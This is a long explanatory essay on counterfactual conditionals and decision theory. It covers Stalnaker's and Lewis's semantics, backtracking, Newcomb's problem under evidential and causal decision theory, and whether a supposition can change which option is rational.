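# Counterfactuals that change whether an option is rational

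## Counterfactuals, rational choice and Newcomb's problem

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", which philosophers write A > C. A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants, relies heavily on counterfactuals, because weighing an option largely means asking what would happen if one took it. The antecedent usually supposes only that the agent takes the option, but some antecedents suppose a change in which option is rational. An example is "If one-boxing were rational, I would be rich", where one-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor. Other counterfactuals involve such a change without mentioning it. Whether these suppositions are coherent, and whether a decision theorist can learn anything from them, depends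 partly on what counterfactuals mean and partly on what makes an option rational. The leading answers to both questions date from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, and the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis contributed to both.

### When a counterfactual is true

Counterfactuals differ from conditionals about how things actually are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. In the first case we imagine learning something new about the actual world, while in the second we consider a different course of events.

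In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) suggested a way to decide whether you believe a conditional. You add the antecedent hypothetically to your stock of beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the consequent then holds. He turned this test into a truth condition by replacing the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might be. The conditional A > C is true if and only if C is true in the world where A holds and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual world. Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w), and A > C is true at w when C is true at f(A, w). A must be true in the selected world, and if A is already true in w, the function must return w itself. All its selections must also fit a single ordering of worlds by their resemblance to w.

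Adding to an antecedent can therefore make a true counterfactual false. It may be true that this match would light if I struck it, but false that it would light if I soaked it overnight and then struck it. In the nearest world where I strike the match, it is dry, so the longer antecedent takes us to a different world, where it is wet. Similarly, "if I took one box" and "if I took one box and that were the rational thing to do" may take us to different worlds with different consequences.

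Lewis thought Stalnaker's condition too demanding, because there may not be exactly one nearest world where the antecedent holds. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and perhaps neither possibility is closer to the facts. There may also be no nearest world at all. For any world in which Lewis is over seven feet tall, there is a nearer one in which he exceeds seven feet by half as much. His own condition therefore considers all the sufficiently near antecedent-worlds: A > C is true if some world where A and C both hold is nearer than every world where A holds and C fails. Where there are nearest antecedent-worlds, this means that C holds in all of them. On Stalnaker's account, one of "they would both have been French" and "they would not both have been French" must be true (setting aside refinements for ties), whereas on Lewis's both may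 be false.

On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, every counterpossible (a counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true) is true. Stalnaker adds to the possible worlds an "absurd world" in which everything holds, including contradictions, and the selection function returns this world only when the antecedent is impossible. Lewis's truth conditions have a second clause, which makes A > C true whenever A holds in no accessible world, that is, no world that counts as possible for the purpose at hand. So "if seven were an even number, I would be rich" and "if seven were an even number, I would be poor" are both true.

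This matters a good deal here. Suppose that the principles of rational choice are necessary truths, as many people take the truths of arithmetic to be, and that they rule out one-boxing whatever the agent believes or wants. Then "if one-boxing were rational, I would be rich" and "if one-boxing were rational, I would be penniless" are both true, and neither is informative.

### Backtracking

"Near" still needs to be made precise, and what counts as near changes with the conversation. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, observed that we can rightly say either that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, though not both together. The shift that matters most for decision theory concerns the past, and Lewis illustrated it with a borrowed story. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still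 furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. So if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

The second train of thought is backtracking: reasoning from a supposed present event to a difference in its past. Lewis did not think it a mistake in every context. He held that some conversations favour it, and that the phrase "would have to have been" is a typical sign of it. But he thought people soon slip back to a standard reading, on which the past stays as it was and Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks in spite of the quarrel. On that reading, a counterfactual that runs from a false supposition about one time to a claim about an earlier time is true if and only if the earlier claim is true in fact. Lewis allowed exceptions for time travel and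 the like, and for a brief transition just before the supposed event. (He derived the standard reading from a ranking of worlds that accepts a small, local breach of the actual laws of nature as the price of keeping the past intact.)

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is very reliable, and the agent knows all of this.

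| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, since it is better whatever the predictor did. But an agent who takes one box can be almost certain of getting $1 million, while an agent who takes both can be almost certain of getting $1,000.

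Dominance alone cannot settle the matter, because the same form of argument sometimes fails badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or not, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he had therefore better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The two-boxer has to explain why her argument is better than his. She answers that studying influences the exam result, while nothing she does now influences what is in the box. The one-boxer replies that her choice is still excellent evidence of what is in the box. They disagree about whether that kind of evidence should count in a decision.

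### Two kinds of expected value

Both sides can agree that an option's worth is a weighted average of the values of its possible results, with probabilities as weights. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Write S for a state of the world, such as the million's being in the box, and val(A & S) for how much the agent values taking option A in state S. Then there are two candidate formulas, each summing over all the states:

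V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × val(A & S)

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × val(A & S)

In V, the weight is the conditional probability of S given A, P(S & A)/P(A), which measures how strongly A indicates S. In U, the weight is the probability of the counterfactual that S would obtain if the agent took A. This second idea goes back to Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), dated May 1972. Gibbard and Harper (1981) worked it out in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should maximise V, so the best option is the one that is the best news about results. Causal decision theory (CDT), in its original form, is the view that one should maximise U, so the best option is the one that would have the best expected results if the agent took it.

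Suppose the agent cares only about money and values each dollar equally, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The probability of the million is then 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both.

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a very wide margin, and it would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If he is right with probability r, V(one box) is $1,000,000 × r and V(two boxes) is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The two are equal when r is 0.5005, which is hardly better than tossing a coin, and EDT favours one box for any higher r.

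To calculate U, we need the probability that the million would be in the box if she took only that box, and the probability that it would be there if she took both. The contents are already in place, and on the standard reading of counterfactuals the past would have been the same whichever she chose. So both probabilities equal p, her unconditional credence that the million is there.

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

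U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead, whatever p is. A few values of p show how this fits with the figures for V.

| Credence that the million is there | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The two figures that EDT compares, $990,000 and $11,000, are in different rows of this table. V assesses each option with the credence the agent would have on learning that she had taken it, so it uses the bottom row for one-boxing and the top row for two-boxing. U assesses both options within a single row. Defenders of CDT will say that the agent is in just one row and cannot choose which. Defenders of EDT will say that she is very likely to be in the row that matches her choice, and that ignoring this would be foolish.

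One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree when the predictor is infallible. Some people who hesitate when the predictor is 99% accurate think that a perfect predictor would make one-boxing plainly rational, because the choice would then be between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Howard Sobel's reply that an agent who takes one box is certain of her million but still would have done better by taking both. This counterfactual describes a case in which a predictor who in fact never errs would have erred.

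Stalnaker preferred U because acting for the sake of the evidence changes the evidence but not the facts. After taking both boxes, he wrote in his letter, it is rational to bet that you will not get the million. If you had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that you would. In his view, this gives you no reason to wish you had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds, not what is in the box. Here an ordinary supposition about a choice changes whether a later bet is rational, but not whether the choice itself is rational.

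### What the causal calculation assumes

The derivation of two-boxing relies on reading the counterfactuals without backtracking. An agent who reasons "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have to have foreseen it, so I would get the million" is backtracking, as in the second train of thought about Jim and Jack's quarrel. Gibbard and Harper have to reject this reasoning. *Two-boxing is irrational* explains that they must hold that one of the sentences "if I were to one-box I would get a million" and "if I were to two-box I would get just a thousand" is false, namely the one whose antecedent turns out contrary to fact. For example, if the agent takes both boxes and the predictor foresaw it, the opaque box is empty, so taking it alone would have earned her nothing.

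Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argued that they are not entitled to this. Dorst suggested that the agent is so confident in the predictor, plausibly, because he is right in nearly all the nearby possible worlds where she faces the choice. But then the nearest worlds where she makes either choice are worlds where he predicted that choice. If he is right in every nearby world, U itself recommends taking one box, by 100 to 10 on Dorst's scale of desirability. Dorst also objected to Gibbard and Harper's test for causal independence, which counts a state as independent of a choice between two acts when it would obtain given one act if and only if it would obtain given the other. Suppose that today is my only chance to visit the zoo. If I went, it would have been true a year ago that I was one year away from a visit; if I stayed at home, it would not. The test makes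 that fact about last year causally dependent on what I do today, which is absurd.

The zoo case shows that the test needs a restriction. Lewis had already supplied one, since his claim about the past covers only statements entirely about the earlier time, and "I was one year away from a visit" is partly about today. The predictor's guess, however, lies wholly in the past, so on Lewis's standard reading it stays fixed when we suppose that the agent chooses otherwise. The nearest world where a correctly predicted two-boxer takes one box is therefore one where the predictor gets it wrong. Dorst found it hard to see how anyone could believe this and remain confident in the predictor. But the agent's confidence is about the actual world. She thinks it 99% likely that his guess matches whatever she in fact does, and she can consistently add that it would not have matched if she had done the other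 thing. Dorst seems to have shown that the causal verdict depends on Lewis's standard reading (or something near it), and that a different measure of nearness would yield the evidential verdict from the same formula.

U also assumes that for every option, some definite state would result. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows the problem with dropping this assumption, using a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Each gets probability zero, so the bet gets a U of zero and looks no worse than refusing it, even though you would lose at least $99 whichever way the coin landed.

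Lewis, who rejected the assumption, instead used dependency hypotheses, which are maximally specific hypotheses about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts. His formula weights an option's value under each hypothesis by the agent's credence in that hypothesis and adds the results. Only two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On one, the million is there whatever she does, and on the other, it is missing whatever she does. The sum is the same as before, and so is the $1,000 advantage. Gallow argues that Lewis's theory and its main relatives are all fundamentally counterfactual. If that is right, questions about what else would be true if an antecedent were true arise for CDT in general, not just for Gibbard and Harper's version.

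### Rational status belongs to an agent

An option's rational status is whether it is rationally required, permitted or forbidden for a given agent in a given situation. In the case with the 99% predictor, EDT requires one-boxing and forbids two-boxing, and CDT does the reverse. Neither camp has persuaded the other. Defenders of one-boxing mainly point out that one-boxers end up richer.

Either way, the status of an act is relative to the agent, because P in both formulas is her own subjective probability and val is her own scale of desire. If she believes that the predictor tosses a coin, V(one box) is $500,000 and V(two boxes) is $501,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. If she thinks the $1,000 is stolen and would pay more than that to have nothing to do with it, taking both boxes is worth less to her than taking one, whether or not the million is there, and CDT requires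 her to take one. Her beliefs about causes matter too. Stalnaker endorsed two-boxing only on the assumption that the case involves no backwards causation. An agent who thought that her choice affected whether the box had been filled would assign a high probability to "if I took one box, the million would be there" and a low one to its two-box counterpart.

We can call the agent's beliefs, desires and available options an option's grounds, since they determine whether it is rational. When causal decision theorists say that one-boxing is irrational, they mean that it is irrational for an agent with the usual grounds, who wants money and believes the facts stated in the problem. Her grounds could have been different. So even someone who thinks that the principles of rational choice could not have been different can understand "if one-boxing were rational for her" as a supposition about what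 she believes or wants.

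## Four ways a supposition can bear on an option's rational status

We can make sense of "if one-boxing were rational" by supposing that the agent's beliefs or desires were different. We could instead keep her beliefs and desires as they are and suppose that rationality demanded something else of her. Other suppositions mention only an act, yet the act's rational status changes when we make them. We can call an antecedent "revised" if it supposes a change in an option's rational status or brings one with it. (This is a descriptive label, not an established term.) A plain antecedent supposes only that the agent takes an option.

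Decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, so for the examples we assume that CDT is right and that one-boxing is therefore irrational for an agent with the usual grounds. Readers who favour EDT can swap the options and adjust the examples.

| Supposition | Agent's grounds | Principles of rational choice | Status of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If I took one box" | Same | Same | Same |
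| "If the clear box were empty" | Different | Same | Different |
| "If one-boxing were rational in this very problem" | Same | Different | Different |
| "If I took box A", where choosing A is a sign that A is empty | Different, because of the choice | Same | Different |

### Acts and grounds

A two-boxer who says "if I took one box, I would be $1,000 poorer" is supposing that she does something irrational. In the supposed world she still wants money and still believes that her choice has no influence on the opaque box, so one-boxing is as irrational there as it is in fact. CDT needs suppositions of this kind in order to compare options, but it is easy to slip into supposing something else. The blog post *Why would you do that?* illustrates this with a person who is afraid of heights and therefore sensibly keeps away from a cliff edge. Suppose we ask how things would be if he went to the edge,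 and we imagine him with beliefs and desires that make going there reasonable. Then we imagine him without his fear, and that may well be a better world than the actual one. CDT would wrongly advise him to go, as though walking to the edge would cure him. A two-boxer makes the same mistake if she pictures herself taking one box because she has stopped caring about $1,000. (Keeping her motives fixed raises a difficulty of its own, namely how she could come to act against them, and Lewis's small miracles are one answer to it.)

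In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) instead have the agent suppose that her decision procedure had a different output. If the predictor made his guess by working through the same procedure, his guess changes along with her act. But she is not yet supposing anything about which output is rational.

Now suppose the clear box were empty. The agent would see this and would gain nothing by taking the box. Both options would have a U of p × $1,000,000, where p is her credence that the million is there, so CDT would permit her to take one box without requiring it. If the clear box contained only a $1,000 fine, payable by whoever takes it, two-boxing would have a U $1,000 lower than one-boxing, and CDT would require one-boxing. In both examples the principle is still "maximise U", and only the inputs have changed. The change must also affect her beliefs. If someone had emptied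 the clear box and left a convincing picture of banknotes inside, she would have the same beliefs as before, and one-boxing would still be irrational for her.

Which suppositions change an option's rational status depends partly on the decision theory. Supposing that the predictor only tosses a coin changes EDT's verdict but not CDT's. Other suppositions do change CDT's verdict. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the participant cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real participant's winnings, one-boxing gains an expected $500,000 because she may be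 the simulation, and loses an expected $500 because she may be the real person.

Some suppositions change the agent without changing whether the option is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile one-boxers with two-boxers, in which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. The predictor notices the disposition and puts the million in the box. "If I had been disposed to one-box, I would be rich" may then be true. But causal decision theorists can maintain that the act of one-boxing is still irrational, because the money is already in the box when the agent chooses.

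### Norms, and acts that change their own status

The supposition "if one-boxing were rational in this very problem" rules out any change in the agent's grounds. Neal lists thirteen conditions that define Newcomb's problem, and the last four concern the participant's mind. She takes herself to know the set-up and the predictor's accuracy. Nothing else she knows makes her think the predictor more or less likely to be right about her, whichever option she takes. She values outcomes in proportion to the money, and she cares only about what she gets on this one occasion. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, likewise count the agent's credences and values as part of the decision problem. So an agent who refuses the $1,000 because she thinks it is stolen is not facing Newcomb's problem, and her case cannot show how one-boxing could be rational in it. Only the principle that takes us from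 the agent's grounds to a verdict can vary. We would have to suppose, for instance, that an agent with the usual beliefs and desires ought to maximise V.

In the remaining case, the antecedent mentions only an act, but choosing that act gives the agent evidence that changes whether it is rational. Suppose a predictor puts money in whichever of two opaque boxes, A and B, he expects the agent to leave. Once she settles on A, she has reason to think it is empty, and taking it stops being rational. "If I took box A" is therefore a revised antecedent, although its wording doesn't show this. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor of roughly this kind, the Frustrater. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking one box would make the agent much more confident that the million is there, but this doesn't affect the status of one-boxing, since two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in U at any level of confidence.

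### Can the status change on its own?

A supposition that changes only the norm may seem to describe something impossible. The following reconstruction draws on work about rationality and about ethics.

1. *Dependence.* An agent's grounds settle which of her options are rational, by way of a general principle of rational choice.
2. *Necessity.* That principle is true in every possible world.
3. So no possible world contains an agent with the same grounds for whom the option has a different status.

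Let G be a complete description of the usual grounds in Newcomb's problem, and let F be the claim that one-boxing is forbidden. Dependence gives us a principle that implies "if G, then F". Necessity adds that this conditional is necessary, written □(if G, then F), where □ means "necessarily". It follows that ¬◇(G & ¬F), where ◇ means "possibly". Philosophers say that status supervenes on grounds, meaning that there can be no difference in status without some difference in grounds. If the argument is sound, any counterfactual that begins "if one-boxing were rational in this very problem" is a counterpossible, and on Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts it is true whatever its consequent.

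Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, defends something close to Dependence. He holds that a person's rationality supervenes on her mind: if all her other mental properties are the same in two possible situations, she is equally rational in both. Someone who intends to drink what is in her glass is no less rational if it is petrol than if it is gin, as long as her mind is the same in both cases. Available options are not in the mind, so Broome would presumably count the options she believes she has. He extends this principle from people to acts with a counterfactual test, on which an act is rational if the person would be at least as rational in doing it as in not doing it. The test seems to require that we suppose only the act, because every act would pass if we also adjusted her beliefs and desires to support it.

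An agent's grounds must include more than her credences and values about outcomes. Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter who calculates the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, writes the results on a card and then loses it. She remembers that the middle door scored 9, and that one of the other two scored 10 and the other 0, but not which was which. She has no time to repeat the calculation. Her beliefs about where the residents are and her desire to rescue them have not changed. Spencer and Wells hold that she is now required to take the middle door, whereas an agent who still had the card should presumably take the door that scored 10. Dependence still holds if we count what the firefighter remembers of her calculations among her beliefs, and so among her grounds.

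A more radical critic of Dependence will say that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, and that many reasons are facts outside the mind. On this view, one-boxing might differ in rational status between two agents with the same minds because the $1,000 in front of one of them is counterfeit. *Rationality and Supervenience* (2020) gives a limited defence of the idea that rationality is responsiveness to reasons, arguing in part that it need not imply a difference in rationality between an ordinary person and a mental duplicate whom a demon has deceived. But even the bolder view that mental duplicates can differ in rationality does not help someone who wants the norm to vary by itself. If facts about the banknotes bear on the status of one-boxing, we can add them to the grounds and run the argument again.

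So Necessity matters more. Dependence alone implies only that within any one world, agents with the same grounds have the same rational options. That could be true even if agents with the usual grounds had to take both boxes in our world and only one box in another. Broome's principle rules out such a pair of worlds, because it compares possible situations, and Broome regards it as a conceptual truth. A critic has to say that he is wrong about this, or that "rational" does not refer to a single status.

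### Could the principle have been different?

The closest existing debate is in ethics. Väyrynen, in *Against Moral Contingentism*, distinguishes pure moral laws from principles that depend on contingent facts. Kicking dogs for fun is wrong, but it would not be if dogs had shells like armadillos and did not mind. Giving dogs shells is the moral counterpart of emptying the clear box. Pure laws, such as the utilitarian principle that we should maximise happiness, do not depend on such facts, and the conventional wisdom is that they are necessary. Moral contingentists disagree. They think two worlds could be alike in every non-moral respect and still differ in what is right.

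Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, brings the dispute closer to rational choice. T. M. Scanlon explains facts about people's reasons partly by pure normative principles, and Rosen argues that Scanlon's other commitments should lead him to accept that some of these principles are contingent and necessary only in a weaker sense. *What is normative necessity* defines one such sense: a claim is normatively necessary if and only if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. We can try applying this to decision theory. If "maximise U" is normatively necessary, it stays true whatever we suppose about the boxes or about the agent's acts and beliefs. Only an antecedent about what is rational takes us to a world with a different principle. Väyrynen reports that Rosen also thinks worlds with different moral laws are more remote than any non-normative possibility.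 A contingentist about rational choice could therefore leave the other three cases unchanged and add that "if one-boxing were rational in this very problem" describes a remote but real possibility.

One possible reason to believe in such worlds is that we seem able to conceive of them. Hattiangadi (2018) argues in *Moral supervenience* that we can conceive of suffering not being intrinsically bad while all the facts on which moral facts supposedly supervene stay the same, and that this shows it to be possible. One-boxers and two-boxers do seem able to conceive of each other being right, but it is less clear what follows. People can in some sense conceive of an unproved mathematical conjecture being true and also of its being false, although one of these is impossible. A philosopher undecided about Newcomb's problem may sensibly say "if one-boxing is rational, I have been wrong for years",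 but she is talking about what may turn out to be the case, which does not require a possible world with a different principle.

Väyrynen objects that contingentists cannot explain why the moral laws of a world should have authority over the people in it. Suppose that utilitarianism is false in our world but true in the world of Wayne, a counterpart who resembles Väyrynen in every non-moral respect. They are under different moral laws only because of a kind of luck about which world each is in. The usual arguments for and against utilitarianism do not refer to which world one is in, so they should be equally good in both. The objection looks at least as strong for rational choice. In a world where rationality required one-boxing in this problem, an agent could still point out that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box, and that her choice makes no difference to what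 is inside. It is hard to see why she would be wrong to take both. A contingentist can say that a different principle simply holds in that world, but Väyrynen's complaint is that such a difference is arbitrary.

A relativist instead says that options are rational only relative to a standard. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), speaks of V-rationality and U-rationality, named after the two kinds of expected value. One-boxing is V-rational and U-irrational for the same agent with the same grounds. Lewis favoured U-rationality, but a relativist would say that neither standard is the correct one. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a work of game theory, presents one-boxers and two-boxers as rational in two different ways, but it also attributes different assumptions to them. If these assumptions are about whether the prediction depends on the choice, then one-boxers and two-boxers have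 different beliefs, and therefore different grounds.

For a relativist, "if one-boxing were rational in this very problem" may be an invitation to apply a different standard to an unchanged situation. An old riddle asks how many legs a dog would have if we called its tail a leg. The stock answer is four, since calling a tail a leg does not make it one. This answer assumes that we describe supposed situations using our actual linguistic conventions. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) deny that we always do, and argue that some expressions shift the conventions, especially when people are negotiating how to use a word. If "rational" can shift in this way, a two-boxer can find something to agree with in "if one-boxing were rational, two-boxing would be a mistake", but she may feel that the subject has changed. *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* addresses the same complaint about suppositions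 that a different logic is correct. Besides, it remains necessary that one-boxing is U-irrational on these grounds, so the relativist avoids the argument's conclusion only for the bare word "rational".

### Which option is "the rational thing"?

The phrase "if I did the rational thing" can refer to the option that is in fact rational. On our working assumption that option is taking both boxes, so the phrase means "if I took both boxes". It can also refer to whichever option is rational in the supposed world. Lewis forces this second reading when he imagines a predictor who rewards the V-irrational choice, "whichever that is". As long as the grounds and the principles stay the same, so does the rational option, and both readings pick it out. Under a revised antecedent, the readings can pick out different options. Consider an agent who always does what is rational for her, and who would go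 on doing so if her situation changed. She might reason as follows.

1. If the clear box contained only a $1,000 fine, I would do the rational thing.
2. The rational thing is to take both boxes.
3. So if the clear box contained only a $1,000 fine, I would take both boxes.

The premises are true, but the conclusion is false, because she would leave the fine where it was. In the first premise, "the rational thing" means whichever option is rational in the supposed world, while in the second it means the option that is in fact rational. The mistake is easier to see in a lottery that number 7 won. If the organisers had drawn number 12, the holder of the winning ticket would still have received the prize, but it does not follow that the holder of number 7 would have received it.

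A two-boxer who regrets missing the million may find another version of the mistake more tempting. If one-boxing were rational and she did the rational thing, the predictor would presumably have foreseen it, and she would be rich. Since she is able to do the rational thing, she concludes that she is able to do something that would make her rich. But the rational thing is in fact to take both boxes, which gets her $1,000 because the opaque box is empty. For her conclusion to follow, she would also need to be able to make one-boxing rational before the predictor made his guess.

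## How Lewis's small miracles treat an irrational choice

A convinced two-boxer who asks what would happen if she took one box is imagining doing something she sees no good reason to do. It is hard to see how she would do it unless we also imagine her changing her mind. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis described worlds in which a small, local event breaks the actual laws of nature and leads someone to act out of line with everything that went before. His example was a president starting a nuclear war. He did not discuss Newcomb's problem there, so the application to the two-boxer below is a reconstruction.

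### Four worlds in which Nixon presses the button

Lewis assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that two worlds that both obey the laws perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or not exactly alike for any stretch of time. If the past and the laws together guarantee that our agent takes both boxes, then a world where she takes one box must either break those laws somewhere or differ from ours throughout its history.

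Backtracking changes the past, whereas the ordinary way of resolving the vagueness of counterfactuals keeps the past and allows a small violation of the actual laws. Lewis wanted an account of nearness between worlds that would explain this. He could have stipulated a recipe that keeps actual history until shortly before the time of the antecedent, makes the antecedent true with as little disturbance as possible, and then lets the actual laws take over. Lewis thought this recipe gave the right results for a wide range of suppositions, but it cannot handle a supposition about no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and it rules out time travel and precognition in advance. So he looked for a ranking of worlds that would agree with the recipe in everyday cases without having it built in.

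The philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection that Lewis used as a test case. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, assuming that the button works. Yet a world where Nixon presses it and some minor fault stops the missiles looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does. So if the nearest worlds are the most similar ones, the counterfactual seems false. Lewis replied by comparing four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

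| | What happens | Violations of actual laws | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the missiles launch | One small | Until shortly before he presses |
| World 2 | Nixon presses the button in accordance with the laws | None | Never |
| World 3 | As in world 1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | Until shortly before he presses |
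| World 4 | As in world 3, but every trace of the button-pressing vanishes too | One small, one large | Until shortly before he presses, and again from soon afterwards |

Lewis held that world 1 must be the nearest, and that four priorities, in descending order of importance, make it so.

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of exact match with actual history as large as possible.
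3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

World 2 breaks no laws, but it never matches actual history exactly, and the second priority outranks the third. World 3 has no war, but it needs an extra miracle and gains only an approximate resemblance to our world, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button and light carrying the image of his finger is still on its way into space. World 4 matches our future exactly, but it requires a large miracle, since removing each kind of trace requires a different kind of violation.

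Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, remarks that Lewis rigged these criteria to get the right answer to Fine. Lewis said openly that we should start from the counterfactuals we know to be true and look for a ranking that fits them. This may even be an advantage for Newcomb's problem, because he fitted the ranking to a case without a predictor, so nobody can say that he chose it to suit two-boxers.

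### The convinced two-boxer takes one box

Suppose the predictor examined our agent on Monday, expected her to take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. At noon on Tuesday she takes both, as she always intended. Under Lewis's priorities, the nearest world where she takes only one box has the following history.

| Time | Actual world | Nearest world where she takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The predictor expects two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty | The same |
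| Tuesday morning | She wants money, believes that her choice cannot affect the contents, and intends to take both boxes | The same |
| Just before noon | Her brain carries on as the actual laws require | A few extra neurons fire, against the actual laws |
| Noon | She takes both boxes | She takes the opaque box |
| Afterwards | She has $1,000 | She has nothing |

The firing is a miracle only in the sense that it breaks the laws of the actual world. It doesn't break the laws of the world where it happens, because no world contains an exception to its own laws.

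Other worlds where she takes one box are less similar to ours. In one, a small miracle on Sunday turns her into a one-boxer, the predictor notices on Monday, and the million is in the box on Tuesday. That world also contains just one small miracle, but its exact match with our history ends two days earlier. In another, a late miracle makes her take one box on Tuesday, and $1 million then appears in the box out of nothing, which is a large violation of the laws of nature.

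Dorst suggested that the nearest worlds are ones where the predictor is right. But by Lewis's priorities, preserving the predictor's record is only a kind of approximate similarity. Even if the predictor's accuracy were a law of nature, a single mistake would be a small, local violation, which Lewis accepts if it lets more of the world match ours exactly.

The agent's grounds are also the same in both worlds until the miracle, so two-boxing still has a U $1,000 higher than one-boxing. One-boxing after the miracle is therefore still irrational by CDT's standard, and "if I took one box" is a plain antecedent.

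The miracle does not make the act irrational. A second agent with the same beliefs and desires might in fact take one box on a whim. Taking both boxes would then require a miracle, but in the world where she does so, her choice is rational. An agent who is still deliberating can compare the two options without knowing which would require a miracle. She needs to know only that the predictor either filled the box on Monday or did not, and that this is the same whichever option she supposes she takes.

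### How firmly is Monday's prediction fixed?

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would have been the case if you had blinked once more than you did while reading a certain sentence. Dorr concludes that the past would have been different, not that a law would have been broken. It is natural to think that the distant past would have been the same and that the laws would still have been true, but under determinism these assumptions together entail that you did not blink the extra time.

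A different past need not change the prediction. It might differ only in the positions of some particles, too slightly for a predictor who relies on interviews or brain scans to notice. But Lewis doubted that two deterministic worlds like ours could stay only slightly different for long. If he was right, it may be hard to find a lawful world where she takes one box on Tuesday and everything before that went almost as it actually did.

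Whether a counterfactual changes the laws or the past matters most with a predictor Dorst mentions in a note, who calculates the agent's choice from the laws and all the facts that will affect it. On Lewis's account, if she took one box, the predictor would start from the actual facts and correctly work out that she would take both boxes if the actual laws held. A miracle he could not have calculated would then make her take one box, which would be empty. If instead the laws held and the past were different, he would start from different facts and predict that she would take one box, so it would contain the million. With this predictor, it seems that the counterfactual version of CDT recommends two-boxing only if we allow the counterfactual to break a law.

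Some causal decision theorists would like to avoid both conclusions. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, argues that your choice has no causal influence on the laws or the initial conditions of the universe, so neither would have been different if you had chosen differently. Part of his motive is that miracles cause trouble when agents bet on the laws themselves. To keep both claims, he rejects the principle that if B and C would each be true given A, then everything they jointly necessitate would also be true given A. His semantics holds fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence. Monday's prediction therefore stays the same without needing a miracle, and the two-boxer gets the same verdict as on Lewis's account.

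Someone could also accept miracles but question whether they keep the past fixed. Lewis's priorities do not mention past or future. He thought they favour a fixed past because departing from actual history takes only a small miracle, while rejoining it takes a large one. An event has few causes but leaves many traces. If our agent takes one box, her memory, the air in the room and the light leaving it will all be different, and a world that rejoined our history would have to undo all of these differences.

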